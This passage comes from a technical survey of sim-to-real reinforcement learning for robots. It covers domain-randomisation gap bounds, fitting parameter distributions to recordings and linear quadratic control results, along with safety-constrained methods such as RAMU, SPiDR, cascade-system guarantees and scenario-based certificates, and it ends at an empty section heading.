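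Without this assumption the loss can grow in proportion to $H$. Suppose the robot must choose one of ten identical one-way doors. Behind one door it earns 1 per step, and behind the others it earns nothing. The training environments differ only in which door is the good one. The robot learns whether it chose well only after going through the door, so a random choice loses $0.9H$ on average.

### How large the gap can be

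With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $H$ in an episode. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any $M$ environments that satisfy the travel-time assumption, the sim-to-real gap is at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}.$$

The loss per step therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt H$, because the policy has more time to use what it has learned about its environment.

If the environments are clearly different from each other, the gap grows even more slowly with $H$. Suppose that for every pair of environments there is some action in some state for which the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is at least $\delta/2$. With $S$ states, the bound is then of the order of

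$$\frac{DM^3\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}.$$

This bound depends on $H$ only through the cube of its logarithm. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightens it by replacing $\log^2(SMH/\delta)$ with $\log^2(S/\delta^2)$, which leaves only one logarithm of $H$ but keeps the factors $M^3$ and $1/\delta^4$.

In general, no training method can reduce the loss much below order $\sqrt H$. Chen and colleagues show that for any policy, even one with memory, there is a set of $M$ environments on which its loss is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$. The proof requires $M\ge100$ and a long enough episode. It uses environments where one of $M$ candidate actions is slightly better than the rest, so finding it takes many trials. The upper bound exceeds this lower bound by a factor of $M\sqrt{D\log(MH)}$.

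These bounds show how the loss grows, but they are too loose to certify a robot. Take $D=M=10$ and set the hidden constant to 1. The general bound is below the trivial limit of $H$ only if

$$H>D^2M^3\log(MH)=100{,}000\,\log(10H),$$

which means beyond about 1.7 million steps. The humanoid in Cha and colleagues' study chooses an action 125 times a second, so it would have to run for 3.7 hours before the theorem guaranteed anything at all. Its training episodes last at most 20 seconds, or 2,500 steps. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of the maximum reward, the episode would need about 215 million steps. The bound for clearly different environments is no help here: at $\delta=0.1$, the factor $DM^3/\delta^4$ alone is 100 million.

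### The base-policy proof

The trained policy is hard to analyse directly because its only known property is that it has the highest average value. Chen and colleagues therefore compare it with a simpler policy, the base policy, whose behaviour they can specify.

Suppose the base policy loses at most $C$ in each of the $M$ environments. Its average loss is then at most $C$. The trained policy has at least as high an average value, so its average loss is also at most $C$. Since the loss cannot be negative in any environment, the losses add up to at most $MC$, and even if they all fall on the real environment,

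$$\text{gap}\le MC.$$

In the corridor example, the policy that tries the left corridor once loses at most 11. Because there are two buildings, the trained policy loses at most twice that, or 22, in either building, however many trips it makes.

If the environments are clearly different, a good base policy can work by elimination. It takes two candidate environments, goes to the state where they differ most, and repeatedly tries the action that distinguishes them. It then discards the less likely candidate. After at most $M-1$ such comparisons, one candidate remains, and the base policy acts optimally for it.

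Some environments may be too similar to tell apart. The base policy then acts optimally for the remaining candidate with the highest achievable average reward, and discards that candidate if the observed transitions depart too far from its predictions. While the predictions hold, the policy receives about that average reward, which is at least as high as the best policy could achieve in the real environment. The base policy's loss is at most of the order of $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, and multiplying this by $M$ gives the general bound.

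The multiplication by $M$ allows for a trained policy that does well in most environments at the expense of the real one.

### Infinite families and rare environments

Friction can take infinitely many values, so a family with adjustable friction has no finite $M$. A grid of ten values would make $M$ finite, but the real friction would almost certainly lie between two of them. Chen and colleagues instead use the probability $\nu_\epsilon$ that a random draw lands within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real environment. If both the trained policy's value and the best achievable value change by at most $L\epsilon$ over that distance, the same argument gives

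$$\text{gap}\le\frac{C}{\nu_\epsilon}+2L\epsilon.$$

The loss $C$ of the base policy still grows only as $\sqrt H$, up to logarithmic factors, with a measure of the family's complexity replacing $M$.

Chen and colleagues state the result with $L\epsilon$ instead of $2L\epsilon$, because they require only the trained policy's value to be smooth. Their own counterexample shows that this assumption is too weak. In it, an agent chooses between two actions at every step. The familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 in every environment. The other gives less than 0.25 in all but one environment, where it gives 1.

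With 405 environments and 100 steps, trying the other action once loses about 0.25 on average. It can gain 50, but only in one of the 405 environments, so it gains just 0.12 on average. The policy with the best average value therefore never tries it. That policy's value is perfectly smooth because it is the same in every environment, but it falls 50 short in the exceptional one, where the best achievable value jumps from 50 to 100 and so is not smooth.

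The example also shows that it isn't enough for the training range to include the real environment. If conditions like the real ones are rare in training, the best policy for training may be one that doesn't check for them. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise notes that, in practice, a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near it.

The probability $\nu_\epsilon$ falls quickly as the number of parameters grows. Suppose the designer randomises six parameters independently and uniformly, and a draw counts as close only if each parameter is within 5% of its range's width from its true value. Then a draw is close with probability $0.1^6$, or one in a million, and the bound is a million times the base policy's loss. Halving all six ranges without changing these tolerances makes a close draw 64 times as likely, provided the true values are still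 well inside the ranges.

### Fitting the distribution to recordings

Recordings from the target can show where to put the probability. Offline domain randomisation fits $\nu$ to a fixed set of recorded transitions before training begins. It uses target data, but the policy never trains in the target. Fickinger and colleagues choose the distribution that makes the recordings most likely:

$$\hat\nu=\arg\max_{\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[P_\xi(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\right]$$

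Here $s_i$, $a_i$ and $s'_i$ are the state, action and next state in recording $i$. The search covers normal distributions over the physical parameters, each defined by a mean and a spread.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that as $n$ grows, the mean converges to the true parameters and the spread to zero, so more than half of the probability eventually lies within any chosen distance of those parameters. In a finite family, giving the real environment a probability of one half changes the base-policy bound from $MC$ to $2C$. With $D=M=10$, the bound then becomes informative at about 53,000 steps instead of 1.7 million. But the theorems do not give the number of recordings needed to reach that probability.

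They also assume that the real environment is in the family and that only a distribution concentrated on the true parameters can reproduce the recorded behaviour. The two-route example violates the second assumption. Under any $\nu$, the predicted chance of a slip is the average of $p$, so a distribution fixed at 0.03 and one spread evenly from 0 to 0.06 fit every set of recorded trips equally well. This happens because the formula treats every recorded step as a new draw of the parameters, although the real floor stays the same. Fickinger and colleagues show that in such cases the estimate converges only to the set of distributions that fit equally well, so the fitted spread does not reliably measure how uncertain the designer should be.

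### What is known for linear systems

More precise results exist for linear systems, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus random noise. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study controllers that should keep both the state and the input small. The designer runs $n$ experiments on the real system, estimates its parameters and then designs a controller in one of three ways:

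- treat the estimate as exact
- minimise the average cost over a region that probably contains the true parameters, which is domain randomisation
- minimise the largest shortfall from the best possible cost over the same region, which is robust control

Treating the estimate as exact can fail badly when data are scarce. In one example, the state grows by 5% per step without control, but the estimated growth is 1%. A controller designed for that estimate is too weak, so the real state still grows by about 0.8% per step. After 1,000 steps, a small deviation has become about 1,900 times as large. Domain randomisation guards against this if the sampled region includes the true value, because a controller that fails to stabilise even a small share of the sampled systems has an infinite average cost.

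With enough data, all three methods have an excess cost that shrinks as $1/n$. Fujinami and colleagues prove that domain randomisation and treating the estimate as exact both achieve the best possible rate, up to a constant. Their bound for robust control is weaker. Roughly, it multiplies the largest error contribution by the number of unknown parameters, whereas the other two bounds add up the separate contributions. If three parameters contribute 10, 1 and 1, this gives 30 for robust control and 12 for the other two methods. They conjecture that robust control really is less efficient.

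In their experiments, domain randomisation and robust control both stabilised the system with less data than the controller that trusted the estimate. They can explain this advantage only for robust control. Their proof requires even more data for domain randomisation than for the controller that trusts the estimate.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) states that all known bounds on the gap under domain randomisation require a finite set of actions. Fujinami and colleagues' result is an exception because it covers continuous control inputs, but it requires a linear system and data from the target.

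All these guarantees assume that training finds the policy that performs best on average, which is hard to prove. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, show that drawing new systems at every training step leads to the best linear controller. The proof starts from a controller that stabilises every system in the family, and the family must be extremely narrow. If the lowest achievable cost is 2, the systems' parameters may differ by at most about three ten-millionths. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that keeps a fixed sample of systems stable and lowers their average cost at every step.

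### How wide to randomise

Rizvi and Tomar tested whether training on a wide range of masses and lengths can replace measuring them. The target was a second simulated pendulum with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the designer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. They varied the number of recorded runs used to estimate the mass and length, and the width of the range around the estimate. The table gives the average reward in the target over ten repetitions, where numbers closer to zero are better.

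| Recorded runs | Training range | Reward in target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters | −749 |
| 10 | Estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate only | −337 |

Training on the range from 0.3 to 3.0 did no better than training on the wrong guess, even though the range contains the true values. Using ten recorded runs to estimate those values removed most of the loss. With any recordings at all, training on the estimate alone beat training on every range around it. The widest of these ranges, 50% either side of the estimate, scored 165 to 198 points lower than the estimate alone.

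The result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' theory. Rizvi and Tomar describe no memory in their policies, so a single rule had to suit both light and heavy pendulums. They also acknowledge that policies trained on wide ranges may have needed more than their 75,000 training steps. Most importantly, with the right mass and length, the simulator could reproduce the target exactly. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to matter more when no setting of the simulator matches reality, and they limit their advice to parameters that can be measured.

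For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) similarly recommends measuring the important dynamics first, then randomising what remains uncertain. It warns that a policy trained on very different dynamics may become cautious even on an ordinary robot. It also recommends testing on parameter settings that were left out of training. Automatic domain randomisation widens each parameter range whenever the policy performs well enough on the current one, so the width need not be chosen in advance. This makes training easier, but the policy's success in simulation does not show where the real parameters lie.

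Real-robot tests also suggest that more variation helps only up to a point. *AffordSim* (2026) trained several models on simulated demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, to put a banana on a plate. At deployment, the banana's position varied within a 10 cm window. The best model succeeded in 10% of trials when the position was fixed in training, 30% when it varied over a 10 cm range, 50% over 20 cm and 40% over 30 cm. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the drop from 50% to 40% is a difference of one trial.

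Which parameters are randomised matters, as well as how widely they vary. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the background, lighting or clutter. The bicycle project found no clear benefit on the real robot from randomising the strength of its motor controllers. Its policies scored about the same in simulation with or without randomised training, so simulation tests alone could not have shown which changes were worthwhile.

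### When reality is outside the family

Cha and colleagues tested what happens when no setting of the simulator reproduces the target. They first show that changing a robot simulator's physical parameters is equivalent to adding a state-dependent torque at each joint. The simulator's equations limit which torques these changes can produce. For example, changing the friction and mass of a rigid robot cannot make its joints springy. Randomising the parameters therefore covers the real robot only if some setting produces the torques that account for its difference from the simulator.

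One study compared ordinary domain randomisation with a method that adds torques from a small neural network, using each to train a humanoid robot to walk at a commanded speed. The robot was 180 cm tall and weighed about 100 kg. The network is never trained, and its weights are drawn at random at the start of each episode, so the policy is trained against many different patterns of disturbance that depend on how the robot moves. Only half of the parallel simulations include these disturbances.

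On an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, policies from both methods walked about equally well. The differences appeared under conditions that the randomised parameters could not represent:

| Test | Ordinary randomisation | Random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Springy joints, simulated | Fell or stood still | Walked at 0.36 m/s (command 0.8) |
| Soft, rough ground and altered feet, simulated | All three policies fell within 6 seconds | All three walked for 60 seconds |
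| Gym mat 6 cm thick, real robot | Every policy fell | Every policy crossed |

The policies had a recurrent memory that let them identify an environment, but they still failed when the real environment was unlike any they had trained on.

Fickinger and colleagues extend their analysis to this case. Let $\Delta$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real transitions and those of the fitted model. This mismatch adds $4H^2\Delta$ to their upper bound on the loss. For a 2,500-step episode, the added term exceeds the largest possible loss unless $\Delta$ is below 0.0001. Even a small mismatch therefore leaves no useful guarantee, although the policy may still work.

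The random networks enlarge the family of simulators but don't show that it includes the target environment. Cha and colleagues capped the added torques at 50 newton-metres, assumed no disturbance when the robot is at rest in its default pose, and tested one kind of mat. A real joint with a larger or different error could still make the robot fall.

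## Keeping within a safety limit in an unseen environment

Domain randomisation extends easily to a constrained MDP. The designer maximises the average reward over the simulators and requires the average cost to stay within the budget. The trained policy can still exceed the budget in the target, because low costs in some simulators offset high costs in others. Several methods aim to keep the cost within the budget in the target, but they involve a harder optimisation problem or stronger assumptions about how the simulators differ from the target.

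### Why an average constraint misleads

The delivery robot now has a cost of 1 for each slip and a budget of 0.05 slips per trip. The reward is now 10 for arriving by the short route, 0 for slipping and 6 for the detour. If training draws $p$ uniformly from 0 to 0.08, the short route averages 0.04 slips, which is within budget, and earns an average of 9.6, so the trained policy always takes it. In a target with $p=0.08$, the robot slips 60% more often than the budget allows. It also exceeds the budget in three-eighths of the simulators it trained in, those with $p$ above 0.05, but this can't be seen from the average.

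The designer can instead require the limit to hold in every simulator. The robot may then take the short route on at most 62.5% of trips, since 0.625 × 0.08 = 0.05. Its average reward falls from 9.6 to 8.25.

This stricter rule doesn't help if all the simulators are wrong in the same direction. In an example from As and colleagues, the agent chooses once between two actions. Either action may lead to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step. Suppose the first action leads there with probability 0.51 in every simulator and 0.52 in the target, and the second with probability 0.50 in every simulator and 0.51 in the target. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a budget of 50.49, the first action's cost in simulation equals the budget. The agent learns to choose it for its higher reward, but its cost in the target is 51.48, which exceeds the budget.

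The simulators in this example are identical, so their worst case equals their average. The overrun is only 2%, and it shrinks in proportion to the simulators' error. The example shows that accurate simulators alone do not guarantee safety, but it does not show that a small error can cause a large violation.

### Robust constrained MDPs

A robust constrained MDP applies worst-case planning to reward and cost together:

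$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal P}C_P(\pi)\le d$$

If the target is in the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, a policy that meets this constraint is within budget there.

The worst environment for reward may not be the worst for cost. Suppose a robot's short route might be crowded or wet. A crowd slows the robot down, so it earns less reward but rarely slips, while on an empty wet floor it earns more reward and slips more often. The planner has to guard against low reward if the route is crowded and high cost from slipping if it is wet.

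This breaks the Lagrangian method, the usual way to solve a constrained MDP. The method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiple until the policy meets the budget. In a single environment, the result is an ordinary reward, so ordinary training works. In the robust problem, the total reward and total cost come from different environments, so their combination is not the value of a policy in any one MDP, and the Bellman update no longer applies. Gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, can get stuck because a change that helps in the crowded building may do equal harm in the wet one.

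Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues prove in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) that this can happen with only two environments. At $\gamma=0.95$, the policy where the method gets stuck can be 3.6 worse than the best policy, on a scale where neither total exceeds 20.

The alternative method sets a target for the worst-case reward and searches for a policy that meets both the target and the budget. Each step improves only the requirement that the policy currently misses by more, so the two gradients cannot cancel. If the search succeeds, the algorithm raises the target, and otherwise it lowers it. In tests on randomly generated environments with five constraints, this method found policies within budget in every setting, while the Lagrangian method failed in some.

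The original paper also claimed to prove that the method always finds a nearly optimal policy. An erratum withdraws that result because the search for a policy can get stuck. Finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard, even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. This means that a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that even deciding whether any policy meets the budget throughout such a set is NP-hard.

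Checking a finished policy is much easier than finding a safe one. For an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set and a small table of states, replacing the minimum in the robust Bellman update with a maximum gives the policy's worst-case cost. A designer can therefore train by any method that works in practice and then verify the result, but may not find a safe policy even if one exists.

### RAMU: giving bad outcomes more weight

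Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search for a worst environment. Their method, RAMU, trains in one environment and imagines variations of each step. If the state changes from $s$ to $s'$, an imagined next state is

$$\tilde s'=s+(s'-s)(1+x)$$

with a separate random $x$ between −0.2 and 0.2 for each coordinate. If the robot moved 50 cm, the imagined moves range from 40 to 60 cm.

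RAMU draws five such variations, estimates the future reward and cost after each, and sorts them from worst to best. It then takes a weighted average, separately for reward and cost. In the main experiments, the worst of the five gets 46% of the weight and the best gets 6%. The training algorithm uses these averages in place of the ordinary estimates and otherwise stays the same.

Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to planning for the worst distribution over environments within a set, with one set for reward and another for cost. The sets contain only reweighted versions of the imagined distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything the variations leave out. For example, if the robot moves straight ahead in training, its sideways movement is zero, and stretching that by 20% still gives zero, so the variations never include a sideways slide.

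The tests covered five simulated control tasks whose physics changed after training. The table shows how often policies met the safety limit, and their average reward and cost relative to ordinary constrained training.

| Training method | Within limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, same parameter as in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
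| Domain randomisation, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Most of RAMU's improvement in safety came from the imagined variations, which raised the success rate from 51% to 74% without any extra weight on bad outcomes. Domain randomisation helped little when it varied the wrong parameter. Even the safest method broke the safety limit in 18% of cases.

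### SPiDR: charging for uncertainty

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, keeps domain randomisation but adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators may be wrong. It starts from the Wasserstein bound, applied to cost instead of reward:

$$C(\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[\hat C_\xi(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\xi}\big[W_\xi(s,a)\big]$$

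$C(\pi)$ is the policy's cost in the target and $\hat C_\xi(\pi)$ is its cost in simulator $\xi$. $W_\xi(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the target's and the simulator's next-state distributions, $d_\xi$ is how often the policy visits each state and action in the simulator, and $L_C$ is an upper bound on how fast the expected future cost in the target changes with the state.

The extra term is an average over simulated steps, so the designer can charge it step by step:

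$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\max_{\xi}W_\xi(s,a)$$

The safety theorem holds because, for every policy, the total of $\tilde c$ in simulation is at least the true cost in the target. If training keeps this penalised total within $d$, the true cost is also within $d$. The argument is the same as for a pessimistic proxy, but with an upper bound on cost instead of a lower bound on value.

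The penalty is larger than the proof requires. Adding it up over a run already contributes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma L_CW_\xi$ per step would be enough, which at $\gamma=0.95$ is a twentieth of the stated penalty. Even this smaller penalty can take up nearly all of the robot's budget. Suppose expected future slips change by at most 0.5 per metre, and the simulators misplace the robot by 1 cm on each of the ten steps across the smooth floor. Ignoring discounting, the penalties add up to 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.048, and the budget is 0.05.

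The theorem assumes that some policy meets the penalised budget. If none does, the designer needs a better simulator or data from the target environment. The theorem also does not limit how much reward is lost, because the penalty may keep the robot out of places that are safe but hard to simulate.

### The algorithm

Nobody can compute $W_\xi$ or $L_C$ without target data. SPiDR replaces the penalty with a measure of how much the simulators disagree:

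$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is coordinate $j$ of the next state drawn from simulator $i$. Training then runs as follows:

1. Draw many simulators at random, as in ordinary domain randomisation, and draw $n$ further simulators for each of them.
2. Run the policy in each main simulator.
3. At every step, give the same state and action to the $n$ further simulators and compute $v$ from their predictions.
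4. Add $\lambda v$ to the cost of that step, where $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution.
5. Train the policy on the penalised data with any algorithm for constrained MDPs.

The method changes only the cost, so it fits into existing training software. In a pole swing-up task, disagreement was greatest for strong actions near the upright position, where small differences in physics soon lead to very different outcomes. A tighter budget would instead penalise every state equally.

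### Disagreement is not the same as error

The theorem requires a penalty at least as large as the true mismatch, but the algorithm bases its penalty on how much the simulators disagree. Suppose the simulators predict that the robot will move between 48 and 52 cm, and the real robot slides 80 cm. The penalty reflects the 4 cm spread in predictions, although the error is about 30 cm. If all the simulators predict 50 cm, the penalty is zero. Conversely, when outcomes are random, $v$ also includes that randomness, so the algorithm penalizes the policy for noise that the simulators reproduce correctly.

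As and colleagues address the gap in an appendix, under three conditions:

- The target, and each simulator separately, must be within $\varepsilon$ of the simulators' average dynamics, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is infinite if the target can do something to which the average gives no probability.
- The state space must be bounded.
- The predicted next states must have some minimum spread at every state and action.

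They then prove that, with a chosen probability,

$$\max_{\xi}W_\xi(s,a)\;\le\;R_n+C_2\,\varepsilon+C_1\,v(s,a),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $R_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

The term $C_2\varepsilon$ accounts for errors that the simulators share, so adding simulators does not reduce it. Because the spread is never zero, a large enough $\lambda$ can make the penalty cover this term too. But the designer has to know $\varepsilon$ to choose that $\lambda$, and cannot learn it from the simulators.

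The constants also make the bound useless at practical sizes. In a task with 1,000 states, eight simulators and 95% confidence, one part of $R_n$ is about 32 times the diameter of the state space, but a Wasserstein distance cannot exceed one diameter. That part falls below one diameter only with about 37,000 simulators. The appendix explains why disagreement can be a reasonable guide, but it does not certify SPiDR's penalty.

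The best evidence that the penalty can work despite shared errors comes from a simulated race car. The training simulators all left out the forces between tyres and ground, while the test simulator included them. Of the methods tested, only SPiDR stayed within the safety limit. Ordinary domain randomisation broke the limit even when As and colleagues widened its range for the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

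This is probably because the simulators disagree most during fast driving, which is also when the missing tyre forces matter most. The penalty for disagreement would then discourage fast driving even though the simulators don't model those forces. It would not help with an error unrelated to the parameters that the designer randomises, such as a patch of oil on an otherwise easy stretch.

### Tests of SPiDR

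As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real robots without training on either. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving the arena. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow commands for speed and direction while keeping its joints away from the ends of their range. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the Go1.

With a suitable $\lambda$, SPiDR kept the cost within budget on both robots. Domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the hardware. It also earned less reward with the car, because its faster policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward between simulation and reality, and SPiDR also stayed within budget when the researchers switched the training algorithm to PPO.

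RAMU followed the commands in 12% of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials. But RAMU was trained in a single simulator with default settings, and nobody tested it with domain randomisation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of SPiDR's advantage came from its penalty and how much came from training on varied physics. There were also few trials. A policy that completes ten trials without a fall could still have a fall rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

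A simpler remedy, reducing the budget during training, did not work on the car. It lowered the real cost, but not by enough, even with a training budget of zero. The algorithm failed to meet that zero budget.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks: the race car, a navigation task and four from the benchmark that Queeney and Benosman had used. In every task except the race car, the tests varied physical parameters that training had held fixed, such as the length of a pole or the density of a robot's body. SPiDR met the safety limit in all six tasks, but neither training in one simulator nor ordinary domain randomisation did. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four benchmark tasks but much worse on the race car. In all six tasks, SPiDR's average penalty exceeded the measured difference in cost between training and test, though only barely for a walking humanoid.

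In three of the tasks, As and colleagues varied the number of extra simulators from 1 to 128. Eight were enough to stay within the safety limit in all three, and using up to 32 added little to the training time.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters more, and it is the least zero-shot part of the method. As and colleagues recommend starting with a $\lambda$ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then test the most cautious policy on the real machine and lower $\lambda$ until the real cost is close to the budget. The first deployment uses no target data, but its safety depends on an initial guess about how inaccurate the simulator is. Later policies perform better but depend on measurements from the target.

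### Cascade systems

The methods so far limit expected cost, so a policy may still break a safety rule occasionally. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) bounds the probability of ever leaving a safe region during a run. The result applies to cascade systems, where inner variables affect how outer ones change but not the reverse. For a drone, pitch angle is an inner variable and position is an outer one.

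This structure allows training in a simpler simulator. The policy commands a pitch angle, and the simulated drone takes it up instantly. On the full system, a separate controller makes the drone follow the commanded angle, with some delay. The proof tracks the effect of that delay:

1. Training limits the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$. The probability of at least one unsafe step in the simple simulator is then also at most $\delta$.
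2. At each step, the tracking error is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous error plus $\beta$ times the change in the command. If the initial error is $e_0$ and the commands change by $D$ in total, the errors over the run add up to at most $(e_0+\beta D)/(1-\alpha)$.
3. Each unit of tracking error changes the probabilities of the next position and velocity by at most $L$ in total variation distance.

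The full system therefore stays safe throughout the run with probability at least

$$1-\delta-\frac{L\,(e_0+\beta D)}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose $\delta=0.025$, $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.5$, $L=0.01$ per degree and the initial error is zero. If the commanded pitch changes by a total of $D=10$ degrees, the drone stays safe with probability at least 72.5%. At $D=40$ degrees, the bound is below zero and no longer guarantees anything. Because $D$ includes every change of command, the guarantee weakens as a flight gets longer or involves more manoeuvres. A faster controller or smoother commands improve it.

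The theorem assumes that the simple simulator, given the true pitch, predicts the outer motion exactly. It therefore covers the controller's delay but not wind or a wrong mass. It also requires random noise in the motion. Without noise, even a tiny difference in angle gives a total variation distance of 1, so no finite $L$ exists.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone flying to a goal at the edge of its safe region. They tried controllers with different speeds and damping, each from 100 starting conditions. The drone left the safe region only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also had the largest tracking errors.

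These results agree with the theorem's general prediction but do not test its bound. The equations of motion in the experiment contain no noise, and the paper reports no values for $L$, $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Training also limited the average cost per step, rather than the total over the run, to 0.025. Ignoring discounting, this limit would allow five unsafe steps in every run of 200, so it does not ensure the 97.5% safety in simulation that the theorem assumes.

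### Adjusting caution as the robot learns where it is

Han and Feng let the policy become less cautious as more evidence about the target environment comes in. A neural network uses recorded steps to summarise the environment as a short list of numbers, called a latent embedding. The policy receives this summary along with the current state. The method uses data from the target environment but needs no retraining there.

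Let $\epsilon(N)$ be the expected error in the summary after $N$ recorded steps. Han and Feng's bound on the deployed policy's cost is

$$d+L_c\,\epsilon(N),$$

where $L_c$ limits how much the cost changes per unit of error. With a perfect summary, the policy stays within its budget $d$.

The bound rests on three main assumptions: the target comes from the training distribution, the policy is already safe in every training environment when it has the right summary, and the cost changes smoothly. Han and Feng state the smoothness assumption for changes in the environment, but the argument holds only if the policy also reacts smoothly to errors in its summary. A robot that switches corridors when an estimate moves from 0.49 to 0.51 could violate this condition even if similar buildings have similar costs.

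To compensate for the extra term, the method estimates the whole distribution of future costs and focuses on the highest ones. It adjusts actions that look too risky by that measure, without retraining the network. If these adjustments reduce the expected cost by at least $L_c\,\epsilon(N)$, the policy is within budget. As $N$ grows, a smaller reduction is enough.

Han and Feng tested the method on the same navigation task as As and colleagues, with larger changes in physics. Some test environments lay outside the training ranges. All the methods in the table met the cost limit of 10 during training.

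| Method | Reward in new environments | Cost (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Training in one simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 |
| Training against disturbed observations | 12.9 | 24.1 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 |
| Han and Feng, without extra caution | 54.2 | 10.1 |
| Han and Feng | 49.6 | 8.9 |

SPiDR slightly exceeded the limit here, although it had met the limit under the smaller changes in As and colleagues' test. Most of the advantage of Han and Feng's method comes from its summary of the environment, and its extra caution brings it below the limit. In a simulated driving task, both methods stayed within the limit of 20, with SPiDR at 18.5 and Han and Feng's method at 16.8.

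The guarantee is weakest at the start of deployment, when the robot has no recordings. Han and Feng prove only that a safe level of caution exists after some unknown number of steps. Until then, the method relies on a level of caution calibrated in simulation. Han and Feng propose cautious estimates for this calibration but use medians in practice, and a median underestimates the error in about half of the simulated environments.

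## Certificates from a sample of test environments

A designer can test a finished policy in many environments and infer how it will do in the next one, instead of assuming a limit on the simulator's error. This works for a policy trained by any method, including methods with no guarantee of their own. The inference assumes that the next environment comes from the same distribution as the tested ones.

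### The worst score among 300

Suppose the delivery robot will work in many buildings, and the designer picks 300 of them at random for testing. The designer knows the slip probability in each one and can therefore calculate the policy's exact value there. The lowest of the 300 values can serve as the guarantee.

To bound its violation risk, take a value so low that only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all buildings score below it. The lowest test score can exceed this value only if all 300 test buildings come from the other $1-\varepsilon$, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives

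$$\varepsilon=1-0.01^{1/300}\approx0.015.$$

With 99% confidence, the policy falls below its guaranteed value in at most 1.5% of buildings. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, the type of policy or the shape of the distribution. But it holds only if the policy wasn't trained in the 300 test buildings, because training favours policies that happen to do well where they train.

One bad building can make the guarantee useless. In an earlier example, 5% of buildings had a slip probability of 0.10 and the rest at most 0.02. About 15 of the 300 test buildings would be slippery, so the short route's lowest value would be −1. The designer can discard the $k$ lowest scores and use the next one as the guarantee. With $N$ test buildings and confidence $1-\eta$, the bound on the violation risk is the solution of

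$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}=\eta.$$

The left side is the probability that at most $k$ test buildings come from the worst fraction $\varepsilon$. With 15 slippery buildings in the sample and $k=15$, the guarantee rises from −1 to at least 7.8, and the bound on its violation risk rises from 1.5% to 8.7%. The true risk is 5%.

The designer should choose $k$ before seeing the scores. A designer who calculates three guarantees and picks the most attractive can claim only 97% confidence, because each has a 1% chance of being wrong.

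These bounds are the simplest case of the scenario approach, a theory of decisions based on random samples of an uncertain environment. The designer picks the best decision that meets a requirement in every sampled environment, and a theorem bounds the probability that this decision fails the requirement in a new environment. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* applies this approach to policies. Its method needs no separate test set, but the designer must know the sampled environments exactly.

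### Interval models learned from runs

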